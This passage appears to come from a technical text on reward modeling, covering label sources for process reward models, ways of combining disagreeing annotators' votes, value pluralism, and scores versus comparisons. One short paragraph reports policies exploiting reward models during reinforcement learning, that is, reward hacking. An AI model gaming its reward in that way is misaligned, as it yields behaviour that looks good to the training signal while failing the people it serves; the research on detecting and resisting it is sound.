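Step labels from people are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In the Monte Carlo method, a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often these completions reach the known answer. Alternatively, a language model can judge each step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on labels from each of the three sources. They tested each version on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first error in a solution or recognize that it has none. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions.

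| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even though they were the fewest. Monte Carlo labels are noisy because a step's label depends on what happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues ran eight completions and counted a step as right if any of them succeeded. If one completion of the Eiffel Tower solution rechecked the division and got 1.1 m, the wrong third step would count as right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) adds that the labels vary with the model that writes the completions.

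The last column reverses the order, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The test also checks only final answers, so rejecting a right answer reached through faulty reasoning doesn't improve a reward model's score.

Whole solutions also have to be rated differently when the steps have Monte Carlo scores. Each step's score already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score alone works better.

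Combining the two automatic methods helped. The researchers kept only solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on the first error's location. Their final seven-billion-parameter model, trained this way, reached an F1 of 73.5 and chose the right answer 67.6% of the time. More data probably explains much of the improvement, because training on a filtered version of the original 860,000 solutions worked only as well as using the judge's labels.

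The ranking in the table also depends on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, which supplied the labels, scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, scored 87.9. A judge as strong as o1-mini might have produced better training labels than those in PRM800K.

People's labels can also be more useful as a filter than as training targets. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a language model write detailed checks of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These checks covered only about 8,000 step labels, but a reward model trained on them to write its own checks beat one trained directly on all 712,000 labels by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. Filtering by the final verdict alone kept almost twice as many checks but produced a substantially worse reward model.

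In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without labels. A language model judges many solutions together, and the reward model learns to place each first error where the language model rates it most plausible. The researchers compared this reward model with one trained on the same PRM800K solutions with human labels. The two did about equally well at choosing the best of eight solutions, at 60.1% and 60.0%.

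The label-free model was more robust in reinforcement learning. One policy learned to exploit the reward model trained on human labels in fewer than 50 training steps, but training with the label-free model finished with no sign of reward hacking. With a different policy, both reward models eventually failed. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained the difference, and they acknowledge their model may be worse than the best supervised ones at locating errors.

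Even a program that checks proofs can mislabel steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the language of the Lean proof checker and labels it with the checker's result. A translation can fail even when the mathematics is right, for example because it misnames a theorem. In an audit of one class of failures, 26 of 30 rejected steps were sound, so the researchers left such classes out of the training data.

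Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. Instructions for human annotators also need to specify whether a missing justification is an error.

People still supply labels to check the automatic ones. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information before answering, compared its automatic judge with the researchers' own labels for the steps of 50 attempts and found 84% agreement. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test built on recent open-ended mathematics problems, took more than 500 hours of human annotation.

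For ordinary text, automatic labels are harder to check. The Monte Carlo method isn't an option for most such text, because a summary or a letter has no final answer to compare with a correct one. In *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o marks up to two good and two poor phrases in a summary. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns a score for each sentence from preferences between whole responses, so it needs no marks.

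## Combining labels from several annotators

When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, they often disagree, so developers have to decide what the reward model should learn from their votes. Simple rules give all annotators equal weight. Statistical models can give more weight to those who seem reliable, but they can also wrongly treat an unusual opinion as an error.

### Voting, averaging and dropping

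The simplest rule is majority vote. If three annotators compare answers A and B and each prefers A with probability 0.731, the majority prefers A 82% of the time. With five annotators, this rises to 88%.

Majority labels are therefore right more often than single votes, but they exaggerate the difference between the responses. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often the labels favor A, so a reward model trained on three-vote majorities would put A 1.53 points above B instead of 1. With five votes, the gap would be 1.95. If the developers train on every vote separately, the gap is 1 however many annotators they hire.

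Graded labels can also be averaged, so that one strong preference can outweigh two weak ones. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA combined averaging with a third rule, dropping disputed pairs. Its labels run from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for most pairs and processed them as follows:

1. Keep the three labels that are closest together.
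2. Drop the pair if those three span more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Drop the pair if the result is zero. This removed 22% of the rest and left 7,118 pairs.

| Labels | Closest three | Spread | Rounded average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | | Dropped |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 0 | Dropped |
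| −3, −2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | Kept: second response is better |

In the last row, two of the five annotators preferred the first response, but the final label is the same as if none had. The spread limit can never remove a pair with five labels, because at least three of them must favor the same response, and labels that favor the same response are at most two points apart. The pair in the first row would therefore have been kept if it had a fifth annotator. A fifth label of 3 would have led to a final label of "much better" for the second response, and a fifth label of −3 would have led to "better" for the first.

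Agreement between annotators, measured by a kappa that weights disagreements by their squared size, was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after pairs with an average of zero were removed. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but part of the rise is automatic, as with the HelpSteer2 scores.

If three annotators picked one of the six grades at random for every pair, about 28% of the pairs would pass the spread limit, and kappa for those pairs would be 0.83. Dropping the zeros would raise it to 0.86, although the labels would contain no information about quality. NVIDIA's labels were clearly much better than random, but we know this from the raw kappa of 0.489 and the small share of pairs that failed the spread limit, not from the kappa after filtering. Even genuine agreement doesn't prove that labels are right,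 because annotators may share a bias toward long answers.

Wang and colleagues used the same rule for HelpSteer3-Preference and reported a kappa of 0.890 after cleaning. They attribute this value partly to the cleaning, along with stricter recruitment and quality control.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Known-answer questions measure an annotator's reliability directly, but someone has to supply the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability without known answers. They were working on patient records, where several observers may disagree and the correct answer is unknown.

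Annotators' accuracies can be estimated from how often they agree with one another. Suppose Ann is right on 90% of comparisons and Ben and Cal on 60% each, and their errors are independent. Ann then agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while Ben and Cal agree with each other 52% of the time. If the annotators are right more often than not, no other set of accuracies produces these three agreement rates.

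With many annotators and missing labels, the calculation requires the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the votes and the current error rates to estimate the probability that each possible answer is the true one. It then recalculates each annotator's error rates, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

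Once the error rates are known, a reliable annotator can outweigh a less reliable majority. For example, Ann may be right with probability 0.9, and Ben and Cal with probability 0.6 each. If Ann prefers A while Ben and Cal prefer B, the votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is. If both were equally likely beforehand, A is better with probability 0.8.

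The method fails badly when errors are not independent. Suppose Ben and Cal both copy their choices from the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. They now agree with each other every time and with Ann 58% of the time. These rates are exactly what we would see if Ben and Cal were always right and Ann were right 58% of the time, so the method would give the chatbot's choices nearly all the weight and Ann, the only expert, almost none.

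Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's method to preference labels. They estimate how likely each annotator is to give each label (first response, second response or tie) for each true answer. This can reveal habits such as calling too many ties. They then train a policy directly on the most probable answers, leaving out probable ties, and report better results than with standard methods.

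They also weight each pair by how much reliable annotators agree, so a 3-to-2 vote counts less than a 5-to-0 vote. But under their formula, even an evenly split pair counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

Dawid and Skene's method ignores how close two responses are in quality. A careful annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time for A and B but 88% of the time for A and C, so someone who happens to get the close pairs will look less reliable. Huang and colleagues write that their reliability scores allow for difficulty, but only the category for true ties represents it in their model. A model must also estimate the responses' scores to account for difficulty.

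### Estimating reliability and scores together

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, do this with a model called Crowd-BT. Each annotator k has a probability η of agreeing with the true preference, and

P(k prefers A to B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

With η = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With η = 0.5, the probability is always one half, so a spammer's votes have no effect on the scores. With η = 0, the annotator always reports the opposite of an honest judgment, and the model reverses the votes. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people choose at random one time in ten is the same as giving everyone an η of 0.95.

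If most annotators are honest, Chen and colleagues recommend starting with η = 1 for everyone and estimating the scores first. If there may be many spammers, a few pairs with known answers give a better starting point. The researchers also add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against each real item, because otherwise the score of an item that never lost would grow without limit.

Another version of the method chooses which annotator should judge which pair next. It balances testing annotators on pairs with nearly certain answers against collecting votes on uncertain pairs. On real data, it reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the labeling cost.

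A different approach gives each annotator s a reliability parameter β_s inside the logistic function (it has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty):

P(s prefers A to B) = σ(β_s × (r(A) − r(B)))

The table shows how often different annotators would choose the better response.

| Annotator | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability 1 | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| Reliability 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 73% |
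| Reliability 0 (random) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reliability −1 (hostile) | 27% | 12% | 1% |
| Crowd-BT with η = 0.9 | 68% | 80% | 89% |

In Crowd-BT, an annotator with an η of 0.9 gets about one in ten comparisons wrong even when the answer is obvious, which fits annotators who sometimes click without reading. The reliability parameter instead fits annotators who struggle with fine distinctions but can recognize a terrible answer.

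Suppose an annotator with reliability 1 votes for A, while two with reliability 0.2 vote for B. A is either one point better than B or one point worse, and both are equally likely before the votes. The probability of these votes is 0.731 × 0.450 × 0.450 = 0.148 if A is better and 0.269 × 0.550 × 0.550 = 0.081 if B is better. A is therefore better with probability 0.646, even though two of the three annotators voted for B.

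When the gap is one point, the calculation simplifies to the logistic function of the total reliability of the annotators who chose A minus the total reliability of those who chose B. Here that gives σ(1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = σ(0.6) = 0.646. It would take five annotators with a reliability of 0.2 to cancel one with a reliability of 1.

Developers can't estimate reliabilities and scores separately without further assumptions. Multiplying all the scores by ten and dividing all the reliabilities by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so developers have to fix the scale. Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability also changes nothing. Honest annotators who prefer A and hostile ones who secretly think C is best can therefore produce the same votes, so developers have to assume that most annotators are honest.

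### An algorithm that resists spammers

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, developed a fast way to fit this model. The difficulty is that each unknown reliability multiplies unknown scores inside a logistic function, so no simple formula gives the best values. Their algorithm, BoRaEM, uses a mathematical identity to replace the logistic function with a quadratic one, whose maximum is easy to find. Each comparison gets a weight

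κ = tanh(x/2) / (2x), with x = β_s × d

where d is the current score of the preferred item minus that of the rejected one. (If x is zero, κ is 0.25.) The algorithm gives every annotator a starting reliability of 0.8 and then repeats these steps:

1. Calculate κ for every comparison from the current scores and reliabilities.
2. Holding the scores fixed, set each annotator's reliability to the sum of d divided by twice the sum of κ × d².
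3. Holding the reliabilities fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle, then shift the scores to an average of zero, rescale them to a standard size and return to step 1.

Suppose an annotator judged 100 pairs whose scores differ by one point and chose the better item in 55 of them. The sum of d is 55 − 45 = 10. At a reliability of 0.8, κ is 0.237, so the update gives 10 / (2 × 23.7) = 0.21. If the scores stay the same, the next round gives 0.20, the reliability that predicts 55% correct choices. The published algorithm also pulls reliabilities slightly toward zero, which matters mostly for annotators with few comparisons.

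Each round makes the recorded votes at least as probable as before, though the algorithm may not reach the best solution. Shejole and colleagues prove that step 4 ends close to the best solution for the current weights, but only by assuming that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range, even an annotator with a reliability of 1 would pick the better of two items at most 55% of the time, so the guarantee doesn't cover most real data.

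The tests of BoRaEM used two real datasets. In one, annotators chose the older of two faces, and in the other, they chose the harder of two reading passages. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the final scores put in the right order.

| | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Annotators | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
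| Accuracy, Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy, BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Estimating annotator reliability made almost no difference on the face dataset, probably because its creators had already removed annotators who failed on pairs with a large age difference. BoRaEM's main advantage over Crowd-BT on this dataset was that it took 7 seconds instead of 138.

The benefit was much clearer when the researchers added fake annotators, who made up as much as 44.4% of all annotators. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately chose the wrong item. On the faces, BoRaEM and two similar methods stayed the most accurate, followed by Crowd-BT, while Bradley-Terry lost a lot of accuracy.

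If 44.4% of annotators are hostile and the rest have a reliability of 1, the better of two items whose Bradley-Terry scores differ by 1 wins only 52.6% of comparisons. This shrinks the apparent gap from 1 to 0.10, so with a limited number of votes, many pairs will end up in the wrong order.

Estimating annotators' reliability can reduce accuracy when comparisons are scarce. In simulations with little data and no hostile annotators, Bradley-Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM and Crowd-BT because it has fewer values to estimate.

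BoRaEM also can't replace a reward model, because it scores a fixed set of items and the policy will write new responses that nobody has judged. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, whereas a chatbot's response usually appears in one pair that a few people judge. Shejole and colleagues leave the extension to RLHF for future work.

The reliability parameter itself can go into a reward model's loss:

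loss = −log σ(β_s × (r(preferred) − r(rejected)))

The network produces the scores, and training adjusts the annotators' reliabilities along with the network. When the gap between two scores is 1, a vote from an annotator with a reliability of 0.2 pushes the gap by 0.09, compared with 0.269 for an annotator with a reliability of 1.

Estimating each annotator's reliability requires enough votes from each person. HelpSteer3-Preference had over 6,400 annotators and about 40,000 pairs with three to five labels each, or roughly 20 to 30 labels per person. If someone with a reliability of 1 judges 25 pairs with a known gap of one point, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.45, so it would be hard to tell that person from someone with a reliability of 0.2. The method suits a small team, such as InstructGPT's 40 contractors, much better.

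A single reliability score per annotator is also crude. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the same person may be reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others. For example, a software engineer may spot a bug at once but not know which of two answers about contract law is right. They describe newer models in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background.

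### Errors and differences in values

All of these methods assume that there is one true order and that annotators who depart from it are mistaken. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where that assumption fails. When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss," some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one.

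Suppose 70% of annotators consistently prefer the secular reply to prompts like this, and 30% prefer the religious one. Crowd-BT would give the minority an η near zero and then count each of their votes for a religious reply as a vote for the secular one. A model with a reliability parameter would give them a negative value, which has the same effect. A majority vote would only ignore their preference. If they also judged factual prompts and agreed with everyone else on those, they would get a middling value and look careless.

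How often annotators disagree over values or taste is an empirical question. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out those with only ties and slight preferences. The pairs they examined made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then assigned one or more causes to each pair in a small sample from each dataset.

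| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as style or an unclear prompt. The exact shares are uncertain because the samples were small and the researchers had to infer the annotators' reasons. Still, it would clearly be wrong to treat all disagreement in these datasets as error. Most of these causes are matters of taste rather than deep moral conflicts, and some are easy to fix. For example, developers can rewrite an unclear prompt.

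Wang and colleagues write that a large disagreement between annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference suggests either that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something. NVIDIA's cleaning rule does not distinguish between these cases, although more careful annotators would help only in the second.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to combine votes depends on why developers are asking people. Annotators may stand in for the developers, applying the developers' standards to cases they have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

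Agreement coefficients and majority vote are reasonable when annotators apply the developers' standards or judge facts, because there is a correct answer for them to agree on. When annotators provide evidence about a community's views, the labels should measure how opinion is divided, so high agreement is not a goal and a majority label discards the relevant information. If annotators have the authority to decide the question themselves, majority rule may be justified as a fair procedure, but only if they were chosen to represent the population.

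Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and using a suitable method for each. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, a developer could use a reliability model to determine the height and a representative panel to find out how much detail people want.

### Training on the disagreement

The easiest way to preserve disagreement among annotators is to use a soft label. If three of five annotators prefer the first response, training on a label of 0.6 brings the reward gap between the two responses to 0.41. Training on the five votes separately gives the same result.

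*Diverging Preferences* compares training on every vote with training on majority votes. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave its preferred response an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for one trained on every vote. Their accuracy was similar, at 66.3% and 64.8%. When the researchers used a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement, both models were slightly worse than chance at identifying pairs that strongly divided annotators.

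If a reward model gives each response a single score, equal scores may mean that everyone finds two responses equally good or that half of the annotators strongly prefer each one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict two numbers for each response, the average opinion and how widely opinions vary. The model treats each annotator's opinion as a random draw from a bell curve with that average and spread. If an annotator's opinions of two responses differ by less than 0.5, the model predicts a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one.

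Suppose annotators' opinions of a short and a long answer are independent and both average 2. If the standard deviation for each answer is 0.2, 92% of annotators would call a tie. If it is 1, only 28% would, while each answer would be slightly preferred by 22% and significantly preferred by 14%. The training loss measures how far the predicted shares are from the recorded ones.

This model was as accurate as Bradley-Terry at picking the preferred response and better at finding divisive pairs. Given one pair that strongly divided annotators and one that didn't, it identified the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. These results are modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so developers who rely on the model to flag disputed responses will miss many.

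To learn who prefers what, and not only that people disagree, developers need to know who cast each vote. They can then train on group labels. Suppose 80% of one group prefer a secular reply and 80% of another prefer a religious one. If each group were scored separately, the gap between the two replies' scores would be 1.39 for both groups, but in opposite directions. If the first group makes up 70% of annotators, pooling the votes gives a 62% preference for the secular reply and a gap of 0.49, which describes neither group.

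Developers can also train on each annotator's own labels. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a reward model whose final-layer weights depend on information about the annotator, so the same response gets different scores for different people. Personalization requires many labels per person, or at least enough similar people to learn from.

PRISM and Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected, were both designed for this kind of work.

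| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it and includes samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good, because the aim was to record their own views. But only one person judged each prompt, so when two participants prefer different kinds of reply, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from their views or their prompts. In part of Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged the same prompt and responses, so developers can measure disagreement directly.

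The choice of responses can completely hide differences in values. If all the replies to the grieving user are secular, religious and secular annotators may well agree on the best one, and kappa will be high. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely, while the models' English responses matched only 41% of them. Only 15% of sets of four responses sampled from the same model contained one that expressed traditional values.

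Simply asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Policies fine-tuned on such data also learned a given set of values much better, winning about 70 to 90% of comparisons with the original model instead of roughly half. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results in that experiment, so it shows that policies can learn different values from the data, but not how well they would satisfy real people who hold those values.

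Even with perfect data on every group, developers must decide what the policy should aim for. Suppose the secular group scores a secular reply at 2, a mixed one at 1.2 and a religious one at 0, and the religious group's scores are the reverse. If 70% of people are in the secular group, the secular reply has the highest average score, at 1.4. The mixed reply has the highest minimum score across the two groups, at 1.2. A personalized policy would write a different reply for each group.

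Comparisons alone don't determine which reply is best for the worse-off group. They fix each group's scores only up to an added constant, and adding 3 to all of the religious group's scores would make the secular reply win under that rule too. The constant doesn't change which reply has the highest average score, but averaging gives more weight to a group whose members agree with one another, because that group's scores for the replies are further apart.

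## Choosing a format and training on several at once

Most published findings favor comparisons over scores, according to Fageot and colleagues. The advantage is smaller, and sometimes absent, in studies that collected both formats for the same responses. Comparisons have a reputation for being more reliable because people supposedly find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to score one.

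### Testing whether comparisons are more reliable

In the 2018 translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, one group of students scored translations and another compared them in pairs. Both groups judged some of the material twice.

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between students | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Alpha after standardizing each student's scores | 0.282 | |
| Alpha between a student's first and repeat judgments | 0.401 | 0.509 |
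| Ease of the task, from 1 (very difficult) to 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Reward model's correlation with edits needed (lower is better) | −0.219 | −0.131 |
| BLEU after reinforcement learning (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves than those who scored them, though not significantly so in statistical terms, and found the task slightly easier. Agreement between students was about the same in both formats until the researchers standardized the scores, which improved agreement on the scores but can't be done with comparisons.

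Which format had the higher alpha depended on how the researchers filtered the data. When they kept only the most consistent students, alpha rose to 0.506 for scores and 0.391 for comparisons. When they instead dropped the translations students disagreed on most, alpha was slightly higher for comparisons, at 0.352 against 0.324 for scores. Students found it especially hard to judge pairs of translations that were similar or similarly bad.

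These alphas are not directly comparable, because a choice records less information than a score. Suppose any two students' impressions of quality have a correlation of 0.28. Alpha would be about 0.28 if they recorded those impressions exactly, as scores on a fine scale, but only about 0.18 if they used them to choose between two translations. The students who compared translations may therefore have had clearer impressions than their alpha of 0.239 suggests. However, the researchers had also picked pairs that differed a lot in quality, which makes agreement easier.

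The same loss of detail makes a single comparison less informative. Suppose an annotator's impressions of A and B are equally noisy in both formats, with enough noise that A wins 73.1% of comparisons. Scoring both answers on a fine scale then gives about 1.8 times as much information about the gap between them as choosing one. Comparisons are the better choice only if people judge more precisely when they see both answers, or if their scoring standards vary too much.

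Scores from ordinary users can be much less useful than those from recruited students. An earlier project had little success training a translation system on 148,000 five-star ratings of product titles from an e-commerce site, and its researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover asked crowd workers to judge 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca, an early open chatbot. Thirteen workers scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined several workers' judgments of each pair and checked whether the two formats gave the same result.

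| | Comparisons favor the first | Comparisons give a tie | Comparisons favor the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores favor the first | 13.1% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Scores give a tie | 12.4% | 13.3% | 15.1% |
| Scores favor the second | 6.4% | 9.3% | 14.2% |

The two formats conflicted on 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for GPT-3.5, which also judged the responses, but its tables show that the figure is for the human workers.) In most of these conflicts, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs.

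Much of the conflict may also come from differences between workers rather than formats, since different people did the scoring and the comparing. If a tie against a winner counts as half an agreement, the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time, about as often as one worker's comparisons agreed with the combined judgment of three others (62.7%). Combining several workers' judgments should have made the formats agree more often than that, so the format probably had some effect of its own. In one example, workers who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who scored them marked the dense response down for not following the instructions.

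The feedback format also affected how well a system appeared to perform. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons. GPT-3.5 supplied both kinds of feedback because the researchers had too few human labels. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and people judged these against responses from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

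| How people judged the responses | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each format came out ahead when people used that same format for the evaluation. With 553 test prompts, a win rate can easily be off by 2 points, so the difference in the second row is negligible. The difference in the first row is harder to dismiss, but the reward model trained on comparisons also had nearly twice as many labels, which cost $600 instead of $150. Still, evaluating policies only by comparisons may make a reward model trained on comparisons look better than it is.

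### Scores and comparisons from the same annotators

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference matches the two formats more closely, because the same annotators scored both responses to each prompt and then compared them. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model separately on the helpfulness scores and on the comparisons, using the plain, margin and scaled losses described under pairwise comparisons. They also repeated the training with each comparison loss, starting from the model trained on scores. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

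| Training | Starting from Llama | Starting from the score-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on scores | 93.0% | |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best version of each format did about equally well, with a gap of only 0.3 points, or roughly nine of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information annotators recorded. The plain loss, which ignores preference strength, scored 1.5 points below regression.

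This ranking varies by subject. The plain loss was the most accurate on mathematics and code, at 97.9% compared with 95.8% for regression. It scored lower on safety, at 90.5% against 94.6%, and on difficult chat prompts, at 80.3% against 84.2%. It could have ranked first overall on a benchmark with more mathematics.

Training on scores and then on comparisons gave the best result. One likely reason is that comparisons distinguish responses with equal scores, which regression can't do. Another is that a network trained on scores already gives sensible predictions when comparison training begins. The choice of loss still mattered, because the plain loss made the score-trained model slightly worse.

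The researchers raised accuracy further, to 94.1%, by pushing the network's weights beyond their final values in the direction comparison training had moved them. They tried about 30 distances, so some of this gain may be luck.

Training a policy on this reward model with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, raised its Arena Hard score from 55.7 to 85.0 and made its responses 27% longer. Direct preference optimization on the same comparisons gave a score of about 53. PPO, a more complex reinforcement learning algorithm, reached only 58.6 with the same reward model, so the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the reward model.

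Because the annotators always scored first, the study can't show which format people are better at. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between their scores, and many annotators probably just based their preferences on their scores. The datasets also differ slightly, because regression can use two responses with the same score, whereas NVIDIA discarded comparisons that averaged to a tie.

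### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Kreutzer and colleagues ranked 1,314 translations together, whichever sentence they came from. Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each source sentence, so scores can't be compared across sentences. RewardBench compares only responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

The constants may also have hurt reinforcement learning in the translation study. Its algorithm compared each translation's reward with a running average of all recent rewards, so a translation could seem good just because its source sentence had a high constant. NVIDIA's version of REINFORCE compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, which removes the problem.

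The reward model trained on scores also had a clear advantage when Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the students with an automatic quality measure. Its correlation was −0.257, against −0.131 for the model trained on preferences, and human unreliability can't explain that difference. The researchers suggest that their simulated preferences were less expressive than real ones, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the constants.

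The scoring conditions also differed. NVIDIA's annotators followed detailed guidelines and saw both responses, so their scores were already partly comparisons. Bansal and colleagues' workers scored each response alone. When the researchers collected scores for two responses shown together, the resulting preferences conflicted with those from the separate scores on 58% of pairs. Showing responses side by side may therefore matter as much as asking for a choice instead of a number.

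### Every format as a choice

To train on several formats at once, developers need a way to put them on the same reward scale. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all feedback as a choice from a set of options. People tend to choose options with higher rewards, but not always:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

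Here β is a reliability parameter like the one for individual annotators. With two responses and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

For other formats, the developers must decide what the options were and which response each one stands for.

| Feedback | Options | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of A and B | A and B | The chosen response |
| Correction of C, narrow view | C and the corrected version | The corrected version |
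| Correction of C, broad view | Every version the annotator could have written | The submitted version |
| An ideal answer written from scratch | Every possible answer | The submitted answer |
| Thumbs rating of B | Up and down | B if up, the answer the user expected if down |
| Error mark in B | Every passage in B | The marked passage, as the worst |

The last row adapts a suggestion in the paper that people could pick out the best part of a robot's motion.

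The options an annotator is assumed to choose from can change what the reward model learns. If an annotator corrects C to A, the narrow view treats this as an ordinary comparison between the two, with a 0.881 probability of choosing A. On the broad view, with B as the only other option, that probability is 0.665, and the correction is also evidence that A is better than B. But if the annotator fixes only the year and submits "1889, 230 m", which is answer B, the correction becomes false evidence on the broad view that B is better than A. On the narrow view, it is evidence only that B is better than C, which is true. Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the options wrongly can lead to worse rewards. The narrow view seems safer for text, where annotators often miss errors.

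The approach comes from robotics, where the options are often less obvious. When someone pushes a robot arm, they choose from all the pushes they could have given. A push changes only one moment of the motion, so the researchers smoothly bend the rest of the planned path to pass through the new position. The push then gets the reward of that new path. Similarly, someone who switches a robot off has chosen a robot that stays where it is over one that carries on.

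*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses the same loss for all three formats. The method generates slightly altered versions of each path that a person demonstrated, corrected or preferred, and trains the reward model to score the person's version higher. This assumes that every piece of feedback is a deliberate improvement.

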